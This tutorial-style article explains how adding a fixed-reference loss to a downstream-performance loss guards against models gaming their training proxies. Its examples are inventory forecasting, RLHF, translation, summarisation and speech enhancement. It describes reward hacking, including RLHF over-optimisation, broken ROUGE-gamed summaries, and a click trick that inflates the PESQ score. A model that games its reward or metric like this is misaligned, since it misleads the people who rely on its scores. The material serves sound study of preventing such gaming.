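# Mixing fixed-reference losses with downstream-performance losses as a guard against gaming

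## Two losses for one model, and what counts as gaming

Engineers usually train a machine-learning model by comparing its outputs with known answers, such as past demand, human translations or the next word of a text. When the model works inside a larger system, they can instead train it on how well the whole system performs. This brings training closer to what people want from the system, but it can also produce a model that raises the system's score without doing its intended job. One guard is to train on two losses at once, where a loss is a number that training tries to reduce. One loss scores the system's performance, and the other scores the model on data that never change.

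A warehouse buys crates of fruit for 2 apiece each morning, sells them for 10, and throws away any left over in the evening. Daily demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 crates. A forecaster predicts the demand, and the warehouse orders exactly that many crates. If the forecaster predicts the average, 50, the warehouse earns 275 a day in expectation. If the owners train the forecaster on profit, it learns to predict 80, and the warehouse earns 320. This is the newsvendor problem from operations research. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives the best order as the quantile of demand at (p − c)/p, where c is the cost of a unit and p the loss from a missed sale. Here that is the 80th percentile. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) points out, for the same problem, that a forecaster trained on the final outcome will learn that a missed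 sale costs more than a wasted crate.

The number 80 is no longer a forecast in the ordinary sense. A manager who uses it to decide how many drivers to hire will staff for 60 per cent more crates than customers want on an average day. The result is worse if the warehouse also pays 6 to dispose of each unsold crate and the profit formula leaves this out. By moving orders from 50 to 80, training has then raised the daily profit that the formula computes from past sales by 45, but lowered the true daily profit by 72, from 200 to 128.

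The forecaster is a component, meaning a trained part of a larger system. Its owners trained it on a downstream loss, which scores how the whole system performs (here, profit with the sign reversed). The computed profit is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the owners want. Gaming means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what it stands for. The guard requires reference data, a frozen set of examples that engineers collect before training and that training does not alter, such as last year's daily demand. A reference loss is a supervised or likelihood loss on those examples. The general objective adds the two:

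minimise L_down(θ) + λ · L_ref(θ)

Here θ stands for the component's adjustable parameters, and λ sets how much the reference loss counts relative to the downstream loss. With λ = 0.1, a change that raises the reference loss by 10 is an improvement only if it lowers the downstream loss by more than 1. This weighting need not stay fixed. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) make the prediction loss's influence on each update decay as training proceeds.

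In the warehouse, the reference loss is the squared gap between predicted and actual demand. For an order of w crates, the profit formula gives 8w − w²/20, and the expected squared gap is (w − 50)² plus a constant. The combined loss is smallest at w = (8 + 100λ)/(0.1 + 2λ), which is 80 when λ is zero and approaches 50 as λ grows. At λ = 0.05, the forecaster predicts 65. If the profit formula is right, the reference loss lowers daily profit by about 11 (from 320 to 309). If the formula omits the disposal charge, the reference loss raises daily profit by 54 (from 128 to 182). Part of this gain is luck, because squared error pulls the forecaster towards average demand whatever the true profit is, and the average, 50, happens to be the best order when disposal costs 6.

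### What the losses measure

Mean squared error is the usual reference loss for a forecaster: take the gap between each prediction and the true value, square it, and average. The usual downstream loss for a decision is regret, which is how much worse the decision turns out than the best decision under the true values. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, survey the methods that train a predictor on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to, and define regret as

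f(x*(ĉ), c) − f(x*(c), c)

where c holds the true values, ĉ the predictions, x* the decision that an optimiser makes from the values it receives, and f the resulting cost. In one of their examples a decision-maker may take only one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predictions of 0 and 100 lead to the right choice, so the regret is zero although the mean squared error exceeds 4,700. Predictions of 2.8 and 2.7 have an error of 0.09 and lead to the wrong item.

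For language models, the reference loss is normally the negative log-likelihood of a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually occur. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token the model gave a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 nats to the loss, and one it gave 1 per cent adds 4.6.

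A policy is a model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs given inputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They then train the policy to produce answers with high scores, so the downstream loss is the negative of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this reward as at best a proxy, and reports that policies optimised too far produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. This is called over-optimisation, which means training past the point where further gains on the proxy lower true quality.

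### Gaming in a real inventory system

Zhou, Arık and Wang (2023), in *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management*, trained demand forecasters through a simulated inventory system close to the imaginary warehouse. Each order depends on the forecast and on the stock already in hand or on its way. One of their training scores, the relative root-mean-square or RRMS, combines the costs of holding stock, running out and fluctuating orders, for businesses that do not know how to weigh the three against each other. The score takes each cost relative to that of a naive forecast and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at 1. Once a cost is very high, further increases add almost nothing to the score.

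On 334 monthly industrial series, a neural network trained on RRMS had a test RRMS of 1.02, against 1.23 for the same network trained on squared error (lower is better). But the RRMS-trained network had a mean squared error of 226.49 × 10⁵, against 13.82 × 10⁵ for the other. When a surplus unit and a missing unit cost the same, its total cost was 17,188, against 5,826.

Zhou and colleagues call this unstable performance and remark that RRMS can be hard to optimise. Total cost is a weighted sum, so comparing their figures across unit prices separates surplus from shortfall. By this calculation, the average surplus fell from about 1,650 units to about 32, while the average shortfall rose from about 3,740 to about 17,060. The network was forecasting so low that the warehouse stood nearly empty, which added little to the loss because the sigmoid is flat at that end. On grocery sales the RRMS-trained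 network erred in the other direction, with a surplus more than twelve times as large, again with a slightly better RRMS. This looks like gaming, though a training run that got stuck could produce similar numbers.

In the same experiments, a model with one adjustable number, which could only scale the previous year's figure, improved its RRMS from 1.27 to 0.74 while its squared error barely changed, so the damage depended on a flexible component. When the researchers trained on total cost itself, they cut that cost by up to 54.0 per cent compared with training on squared error. Training on a downstream score can therefore work very well if the score includes the costs that matter.

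Formal definitions of gaming differ on how much harm they require. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Practically every useful proxy is hackable by that standard, so the definition is a poor guide to which ones to worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward relative to some base policy, such as typical human driving. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this second definition and calls it the less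 strict of the two.

When the RRMS-trained inventory network is compared with a base policy, whether it has hacked its score depends on the prices of surplus and shortage, which RRMS leaves out. Suppose the base policy is the forecaster trained on squared error. If surplus and shortage are priced equally, the RRMS-trained network does far worse than the base and has hacked its score. If holding a unit costs ten times as much as missing a sale, the same network costs less than the base (17,474 against 20,660), and keeping the warehouse almost empty is a sensible policy.

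Strange outputs alone do not prove gaming either. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, trained a small network to help choose advertising channels, scoring it on the number of customers the chosen channels would reach. When it picked ten channels, it reached about 73 customers, compared with 46 for the same network trained on squared error, although its squared error was 17 times as high. It predicted a total of at least 13 for every channel, when most true totals were below 1. It still ranked the channels almost correctly, and choosing channels required only the ranking. The wrong totals do no harm if the advertiser wants only the decision, but they would mislead anyone who used them to estimate how many customers a channel reaches.

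### Forgetting and overfitting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when training on a new objective overwrites them. It can happen even when the proxy is sound and the progress on the new task is real. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI language model, got worse on public language benchmarks during RLHF. To counter this, OpenAI used PPO-ptx, which adds a likelihood term on pretraining text to the reinforcement-learning objective.

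Overfitting means that the component has fitted chance patterns in a small or noisy downstream sample. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, warn that training on decision quality tends to bias predictions, especially when data are scarce, and *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) raises the same concern about noisy data in budget allocation. Liu explains that an optimiser maps many different predictions to the same decision, so a loss on the decision discards much of the information in each data point. Learning from decisions is therefore slower than learning from prediction errors if the family of models being trained contains the true one. If it does not, discarding this information helps, because training then focuses a limited model on the errors that change decisions.

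Testing on new data helps distinguish these failures. An overfitted component does well on its training sample but badly on new cases from the same source. A component that games its proxy still scores well on new cases, as the RRMS-trained network did, so detecting the gaming requires a measure closer to the real aim. To detect forgetting, engineers have to test tasks that the new training left out.

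A reference loss most directly reduces forgetting, because it keeps in training whatever old material the reference data contain. It helps against overfitting by restoring information that the downstream loss discards. In the warehouse, for example, each past day's record includes the actual demand as well as the profit. Its effect on gaming is less certain. Squared error rose sixteenfold in the inventory experiment, so a reference loss would have heavily penalized the empty warehouse, but Zhou and colleagues compared the objectives without mixing them. A reference loss would not penalize an exploit that leaves the outputs on the reference examples unchanged. Its protection against gaming therefore depends largely on coverage, the degree to which the data include the inputs and outputs a policy may reach.

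### Other ways to hold a model in place

Engineers also anchor a component by starting from a pretrained model. Yang and colleagues describe this practice in forecasting, where developers train first on squared error and then on the decision loss. Pretraining sets the starting point for the second phase, but it doesn't keep the component near that point afterwards. Stopping early limits how far the component moves. However, someone has to recognise when to stop, and they can't tell from the proxy because it keeps improving during over-optimisation.

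The anchor that people most easily confuse with a reference loss is the KL penalty, which most RLHF systems use. It charges the policy for diverging from a frozen copy of an earlier model. RLHF researchers call that copy the "reference model", which adds to the confusion, since it is a model and not a dataset. Lambert gives the quantity in a form that engineers can estimate from samples:

KL penalty: average of log π(y) − log π_frozen(y), over answers y that the policy π itself produces

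Reference loss: average of −log π(y), over answers y in the fixed data

The KL penalty is computed over the policy's own outputs, while the reference loss is computed over the reference data. Suppose the frozen model answers a question with A or B about half the time each, and with C once in 10,000 times. The reference data contain A and B equally often and never C. If the policy shifts to answering C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, the KL penalty is about 3.9 nats, because the policy now often gives an answer the frozen model found very unlikely. The reference loss rises by only 0.69 nats, because it depends only on how much rarer A and B have become. If the policy instead answers A almost always and B once in a million times, the KL penalty is only about 0.69 nats, since the frozen model often answered A too. The reference loss rises by about 6.2 nats, because half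 of the data consist of an answer the policy almost never gives.

The KL penalty and the reference loss also cover different inputs. Engineers compute the KL penalty on the prompts of the reinforcement-learning run, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that those prompts don't use. They can compute a reference loss on any text they have kept, including text very different from those prompts, but it never scores the answers the policy has newly learned to give. An objective can contain both, as in Lambert's general formula for RLHF, which subtracts a penalty from the reward on the policy's own answers and adds the log-likelihood of pretraining text, with a separate weight for each.

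## How the two losses are combined in a training step

Training changes a component's parameters through many small updates. Each update uses a gradient, which lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. With two losses, engineers compute two gradients and add them:

θ ← θ − η (g_down + λ · g_ref)

They estimate g_down and g_ref on small batches of examples. The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

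Suppose the warehouse's forecaster currently predicts 50 crates and λ is 0.05. The engineers draw a reference batch of four past days, on which customers wanted 20, 40, 45 and 75 crates. The average is 45, so g_ref, the slope of the mean squared gap, is 2 × (50 − 45) = 10. They then run the ordering system on four other days, with demands of 30, 60, 70 and 90. It orders 50 crates each day and earns 350 on average. To get a gradient, they calculate what one more crate would have earned each day, which is minus 2 on the first day, because it would not have sold, and 8 on each of the others. The average is 5.5, and since the downstream loss is profit with the sign reversed, g_down is −5.5. Adding λ × g_ref gives a combined gradient of 0.5 − 5.5 = −5. With a learning rate of 1, the forecast moves from 50 to 55, and the next update starts from there with fresh batches.

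*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same sequence for InstructGPT. The policy answered 512 prompts at a time, and a reward model scored the answers. The researchers split these into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, they computed the reinforcement-learning gradient, then the gradient on 512 pretraining examples, and accumulated both in the same buffers, with the pretraining gradient multiplied by 27.8. With one update per minibatch, training on 256,000 answers took about 4,000 updates. The coefficient of 27.8 corresponds to λ, but its size does not show that InstructGPT had a stronger anchor than the warehouse, because λ depends on the units of both losses.

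### Differentiating through the system

The warehouse engineers found the downstream gradient by following a small change in the forecast through to the profit. For a predictor that feeds an optimiser, Mandi and colleagues write this calculation with the chain rule:

dL/dθ = (dL/dx*) · (dx*/dĉ) · (dĉ/dθ)

The factors, from right to left, give how the parameters affect the predictions ĉ, how the predictions affect the decision x*, and how the decision affects the loss. Standard software computes the outer two. The middle factor is harder to compute because the decision comes from a solver, usually with no formula to differentiate.

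For many problems the middle factor is also useless. A linear program, in which the objective and constraints are all linear, has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed decisions. A small change in the predictions normally leaves the solver at the same corner, and a larger one makes it jump to another, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. If the warehouse's supplier sold only pallets of 20 crates, for example, forecasts of 50 and 51 would lead to the same order. Researchers avoid this problem by smoothing the optimisation problem or by replacing regret with a related loss that has usable slopes. Training also takes a lot of compute, because the solver has to run for every example on every pass through the data.

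### Sampling outputs and reinforcing the better ones

Language models have a similar break. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, samples one, and uses it as the next input (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026, *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*). Engineers cannot differentiate through the sampling step, but they can still train the model with the policy gradient, which involves sampling answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable.

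Its derivation is short. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible outputs y, where π(y) is the output's probability and r(y) its reward. Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is the sum of r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient is

∇ E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

where E is an average over outputs that the policy itself produces. Engineers estimate it from a few samples, and negate it to obtain g_down. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) emphasises how general the method is: it needs only the final value of the score, so it works with discrete choices and with simulators whose insides nobody can differentiate.

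The drawback of the sampling estimate is noise. Suppose the warehouse draws its order from a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 5, on a day when customers want 70 crates. One more crate would earn 8, and differentiation finds this from a single run. The sampling estimate multiplies the day's profit by (order − 50)/25. An order of 55 earns 440 and gives an estimate of 88, while an order of 45 earns 360 and gives −72. These average to the correct value of 8, but each is far from it.

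Most of this noise comes from the large profit that the warehouse earns whichever order it draws, and subtracting a baseline removes that part. If the baseline is 400, the profit from ordering 50, both orders give exactly 8. Subtracting it doesn't change the average estimate, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero. Some noise remains, since an order of 51 now gives 0.3 and an order of 60 gives 32.

PPO, which was used to train InstructGPT, estimates its baseline with a second network. GRPO, a later method that Asadulaev and colleagues analyse, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token gets its answer's weight, so the update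 also discourages the correct steps in a wrong answer.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that the variance of the sampling estimate often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, so longer outputs tend to make the estimate noisier. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014) proves that, even for a single bell-curve variable with a quadratic cost, sampling always has higher variance than differentiation. If the cost is half the square of the variable, and the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the variances are 7.5 for sampling and 1 for differentiation. Differentiation can have the higher variance, however, when the score is a very rough or sharply peaked function of the output, because the local slope is then a poor guide.

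The noise matters more in some experiments than in others. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a small test in which sampling gradients sometimes produced unstable policies that failed to optimise the target, while gradients from differentiation stayed stable. Silvestri, Berden and colleagues had more success in *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023). They added random noise to a predictor's forecasts during training and standardised the regrets within each minibatch. On a problem of choosing among 50 items of uncertain weight, with the middle of three penalty levels for choosing too much, relative regret was 0.178, compared with 0.319 for a predictor trained on accuracy. Training took about 129 passes through the data instead of 34.

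Their objective contained no reference loss. In a smaller version of the problem, with no extra penalty for overfilling, regret was slightly better (0.385 against 0.403), but mean squared error was much worse (about 820,000 against 99).

### Where the two gradients balance

Training comes to rest when the summed gradient is zero:

g_down = −λ · g_ref

In the warehouse, with λ at 0.05, the gradients of the two losses cancel at 65 crates. One more crate would add 1.5 to the expected profit, but it would also raise the squared error by about 30, which λ scales to 1.5.

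A smooth loss has a zero gradient at its minimum, and the equation implies that if one loss's gradient is zero at the resting point, the other's is too. In that case, the two losses do not conflict there. Otherwise, neither loss is at its minimum, and the resting point is a compromise between them, with λ determining where it falls.

An example with a single parameter θ shows how the size of λ affects gaming. Suppose the proxy reward is θ, the true value is θ − θ²/2, the reference loss is θ²/2, and training starts at θ = 0. The proxy reward and the true value both rise until θ reaches 1. After that, the proxy reward keeps rising but the true value falls, becoming negative past θ = 2. The downstream loss is −θ, so its gradient is −1, and the gradient of the reference loss is θ. With the reference loss weighted by λ, the combined gradient is −1 + λθ, which is zero at θ = 1/λ.

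| λ | Resting point θ (also the proxy reward) | Reference loss | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

With λ at 0.25, the anchor is too weak to prevent gaming. The proxy reward is four times as high as with λ at 1, but the component is worse than before training. With λ at 4, the anchor prevents gaming but also prevents more than half of the available improvement. Without any reference loss, θ grows as long as training continues.

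With λ at 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.1, true value peaks after 11 updates and turns negative after 28, while the proxy reward rises throughout. An engineer who tested only a short run might conclude that this weight was safe.

The balance also holds only on average, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Suppose sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 to every downstream gradient. With λ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, θ fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, and the average true value is −0.16 instead of 0.5. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 raises the average true value to 0.44 but slows training.

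The example makes the guard look more effective than it usually would be. Its reference loss is exactly the term that the proxy leaves out, so λ = 1 reproduces the true value. Real reference data rarely match the proxy's error this well, and a reference loss cannot constrain a parameter that does not affect that loss. Engineers also do not know the true value in advance, so they have to choose λ by other means.

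### Summing, alternating and mixing

Developers of language models often avoid having to balance the two losses by training in stages. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they usually run supervised training first and reinforcement learning afterwards. In the one-parameter example, this amounts to starting at θ = 0 and then setting λ to zero.

Some recent methods keep both losses throughout training. *SRFT* (2025) reports a preliminary reasoning experiment in which adding the supervised and reinforcement-learning losses trained a model more efficiently than using them in sequence. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compares reinforcement learning alone, two-stage training and a sum with λ fixed at 1 on school mathematics problems. The head start from supervised training faded as reinforcement learning went on. The paper concludes that some supervised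 updates do not help the reward, and its method aims to extract the ones that do.

This approach makes sense when demonstrations are meant to speed up learning and the reward is trustworthy, as it largely is for mathematics problems with checkable answers. It would weaken a guard against gaming, because it would filter out the reference updates that lower the reward, which are the useful ones when a component starts to exploit its proxy.

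Engineers can also alternate between the losses, using only one in each update. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) lists two such schemes for models that learn to communicate: choosing at random between a supervised and a self-play update at each step, or repeating a fixed schedule of *l* self-play updates followed by *m* supervised ones. The ratio of updates then largely replaces λ in setting the balance between the losses.

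In the one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a reward update adds 0.1 to θ and a reference update reduces it by 10%. If the two alternate, θ ends up moving between 0.9 and 1, close to the resting point for λ = 1. With four reward updates for each reference update, it moves between 3.6 and 4, close to the resting point for λ = 0.25. If the same ratio is run in longer blocks, with 40 reward updates followed by 10 reference updates, θ swings between about 2.1 and 6.1, and the true value between −0.2 and −12.7. The component's quality then depends heavily on when in the cycle training stops.

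Adam, the optimiser used to train InstructGPT, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If each loss had its own Adam optimiser, multiplying one loss by λ would therefore barely change its steps, and the balance between the losses would depend on the learning rates and the number of updates. Adding the gradients before the Adam step, as Ouyang and colleagues did, preserves the intended ratio between them.

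A third option is to put reference examples and sampled answers in one batch and average over all the tokens. This is easy for language models because both losses give each token a gradient equal to a weight times the gradient of its log-probability. The weight is 1 for a reference token, and for a sampled token it depends on the reward. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses this design and compares it with a separate supervised loss that has a fixed coefficient of 0.1 or 0.5.

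A shared average over reference and sampled tokens sets λ implicitly. If a batch contains 2,000 reference tokens and 8,000 sampled tokens, and each loss is an average per token, the reference loss has a quarter of the weight of the downstream loss, so the implied λ is 0.25. If the policy starts writing answers twice as long, the same batch contains 16,000 sampled tokens and the implied λ falls to 0.125. Unsuccessful answers also dilute the reference loss, because their tokens count in the average even though their loss terms have zero weight. A policy that games its reward by writing longer answers would therefore reduce the influence of the reference loss, unless the engineers fix the proportion of reference tokens or return to a separate coefficient.

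## Keeping text and speech natural when an automatic metric is the reward

Several years before InstructGPT, engineers mixed a likelihood loss with a reward in systems that translate or summarise text. The reward came from an automatic metric, which compares the system's text with text a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, measures how many of the output's single words and runs of two to four words also occur in the human translation, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, is a family of similar overlap scores. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

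Few settings are more favourable to a reference loss than this one. The metric and the likelihood loss use the same human texts, so the reference data cover every input on which the policy is rewarded.

### What the metric corrects

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons for training on the metric, one of which is exposure bias. During likelihood training, the model predicts each word of the human text from the human words before it, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including the wrong ones. If it gets 2 per cent of words wrong, about a third of its 20-word sentences will contain a mistake, after which the model is continuing a kind of text that was not in its training data. Feeding the model some of its own words during likelihood training only partly fixes this, because the target words stay the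 same. In the paper's example, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth target word is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write it twice.

The other reason is that the likelihood loss differs from the score researchers use to judge the system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) adds that likelihood training does not explicitly rank wrong outputs, so nothing in the loss directly makes a translation with one wrong word more probable than nonsense. Reinforcement learning on a metric addresses both problems because it scores complete texts that the model itself has written.

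Overlap is a crude measure of quality, though. Wu and colleagues scored single sentences with GLEU, a variant of BLEU. It counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the human translation, divides that count by the total number of such runs in each text, and takes the smaller ratio. Suppose the human translation is "the shop sold every crate by noon". The output "the shop sold no crate by noon" matches 12 runs out of 22 and scores 0.55, although it means the opposite. "All the crates had sold by midday" matches 3 out of 22 and scores 0.14, although it means nearly the same thing.

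Ranzato and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning to work from a random start. With about 10,000 possible words at each position, a random policy almost never produces anything that earns a reward. So they started from a likelihood-trained model and switched gradually from the likelihood loss to the reward, beginning with the last few words of each sentence. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-English translation, and ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22 on writing news headlines.

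The gains were partly specific to the metric. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the model trained on likelihood alone. One story reported that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. In the reward-trained model's headline, Greece "does not take radical measures", which reuses the story's words but drops the condition.

### Google's translation system

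Wu and colleagues first trained their system on likelihood until it stopped improving, and then refined it on a mixture:

maximise expected GLEU + 0.017 · log-likelihood of the human translation

Here λ is 0.017. Even this small weight gives the log-likelihood a large effect on the objective, because the log-likelihood is a sum over all the tokens in a sentence, while GLEU cannot exceed 1. If the model halves the probability of every token in a 25-token translation, the log-likelihood falls by 17.3 nats. This lowers the objective by 0.29, as much as a 0.29 drop in expected GLEU would.

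The refinement raised the average BLEU of single English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92. English-to-German BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development data but not on the test set (24.67 before, 24.60 after). Human raters then scored 500 English-to-French examples from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The translations came from eight models combined, whose BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16 with refinement. Their average rating was 4.46 before and 4.44 after. Human translations averaged 4.82, so there was still room for improvement.

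Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, that the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match what raters value. Because of these doubts, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

Another of their results indicates where some of the extra BLEU came from. Engineers can adjust a model's search for the best translation to correct for length and for source words left untranslated. On the development set, the best adjustments raised the likelihood-trained model's score from 30.3 to 31.4, but the refined model's only from 32.0 to 32.2, so the advantage of reinforcement learning shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8.

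They added the likelihood term to stabilise training, and reported no system refined on GLEU alone. The ratings are therefore much better evidence of whether the metric helped than of whether the likelihood term prevented harm. The term may have kept the translations from getting worse, or the refinement may have been too mild to damage them even without it.

### Summaries with and without the likelihood term

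Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, made the comparison missing from Google's work. They trained a summariser on about 287,000 news articles, first on likelihood and then either on a ROUGE-L reward alone or on a mixture of that reward and likelihood. They noted that a model can game a metric like ROUGE without becoming more readable, and they expected the likelihood loss to keep the summaries natural.

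Their mixture gave the reward a weight of 0.9984 and the likelihood loss a weight of 0.0016, so λ was about 0.0016, a tenth of Google's. For a summary of average length (53 tokens), halving the probability of every token would raise the mixed loss about as much as a 6-point drop in ROUGE-L.

For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which system wrote it. The ROUGE scores come from the full test set.

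| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only system had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. The mixture kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and raters preferred it to both other systems. Its lead over likelihood alone is small, and Paulus and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings. Its lead of almost three points in readability over the reward-only system is much harder to attribute to chance.

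One test article is about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary ends with the fragments "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 44 for the mixture. The human summary mentions that Lewis Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" his team-mate Nico Rosberg. The reward-only summary contains nearly all of these words, but they are spread over several broken sentences, and it wrongly says that Button, who didn't start the race, beat Rosberg in it.

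The likelihood term works well against this exploit because human summaries end with a complete sentence. After that sentence, the likelihood loss pushes probability towards the end-of-text marker, which leaves little for a stray "And". The likelihood term gives less protection against fluent mistakes. The mixture's summary of the same article describes Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but false, and the likelihood-only summary also contains a made-up fact about him. Raters scored readability and relevance but not accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mixture made the summaries more truthful.

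The form of gaming also depended on the metric. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

### Speech that scores well and sounds bad

Speech enhancement removes noise from recordings. Its most common quality metric, PESQ, compares the cleaned-up speech with a clean recording of the same words and predicts the rating listeners would give. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained the same network once on squared error against the clean recording and once on PESQ alone, and named the second version the PESQetarian.

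The PESQetarian reached a PESQ of 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art, while the squared-error network reached 2.78 and the untreated noisy recordings 1.97. On POLQA, a newer metric that has officially replaced PESQ, the PESQetarian scored lowest at 1.46, compared with 3.87 for the squared-error network and 3.11 for the noisy recordings. Ten audio experts who listened to ten samples rated the squared-error network best of the trained systems and the PESQetarian worst of everything they heard, including the untreated recordings. The researchers attributed the PESQetarian's low rating to high-pitched artefacts.

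To find other loopholes, they trained another network to raise PESQ while distorting the speech as much as possible, the opposite of what a reference loss rewards. This network put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then produced the click without a network, by replacing the first audio sample of each noisy file with the number 666. This raised PESQ to 3.46 without removing any noise, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

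The click works because PESQ first brings the two recordings to the same loudness. A single huge value distorts the loudness estimate, which makes PESQ greatly underestimate the noise. PESQ does not detect the click itself because the next stage multiplies the first sample by zero. De Oliveira and colleagues fixed this flaw with a more robust loudness estimate, but the PESQetarian exploits a different one, so this repair would not have been enough.

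They also adjusted the audio of six recordings directly, using a differentiable approximation of PESQ. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually fell while the approximation was still improving. This over-optimisation adds to the original problem, because the approximation was a proxy for PESQ, which is itself a proxy for human hearing.

#### Adding a loss on clean speech

The PESQetarian researchers did not train a network on PESQ and a clean-speech loss together, but they warned that this combination would need careful weighting. Three of them, Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024), tried it the same year in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*. They trained a generative model on its error against the clean recording, minus a weight times PESQ, so a smaller weight means a stronger anchor to the clean recording. The table also gives the signal-to-distortion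 ratio in decibels, which compares the power of the speech with that of everything else in the output.

| System | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 |
| PESQ alone (the PESQetarian) | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 |
| Clean-speech loss, PESQ weight 0.001 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 8.3 |
| Clean-speech loss, PESQ weight 0.0005 | 3.50 | 4.25 | 14.1 |
| Clean-speech loss, PESQ weight 0.00025 | 3.44 | 4.20 | 15.3 |
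| Clean-speech loss only | 2.91 | 4.15 | 19.4 |

At −19.8 decibels, the distortion has about 95 times the power of the speech. None of the mixtures has nearly that much distortion, and their POLQA scores are as good as without PESQ or slightly better. The clean-speech loss therefore seems to have removed the gross exploit, although the comparison is inexact because the PESQetarian was a different kind of model. Some distortion remained. With the largest PESQ weight, the signal-to-distortion ratio was no better than in the noisy recordings, and smaller weights only partly restored it.

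A later experiment on the same benchmark found more damage. Yang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Training Objectives for Flow Matching-Based Speech Enhancement*, added PESQ to the loss of another type of generative model that also learns from clean speech, and kept the reference loss throughout. In the version they recommend, PESQ rose from 3.08 to 3.70, but the signal-to-distortion ratio fell from 18.8 to 5.3 decibels, below that of the noisy recordings. The share of words a speech recogniser got wrong rose from 2.4 to 4.0 per cent.

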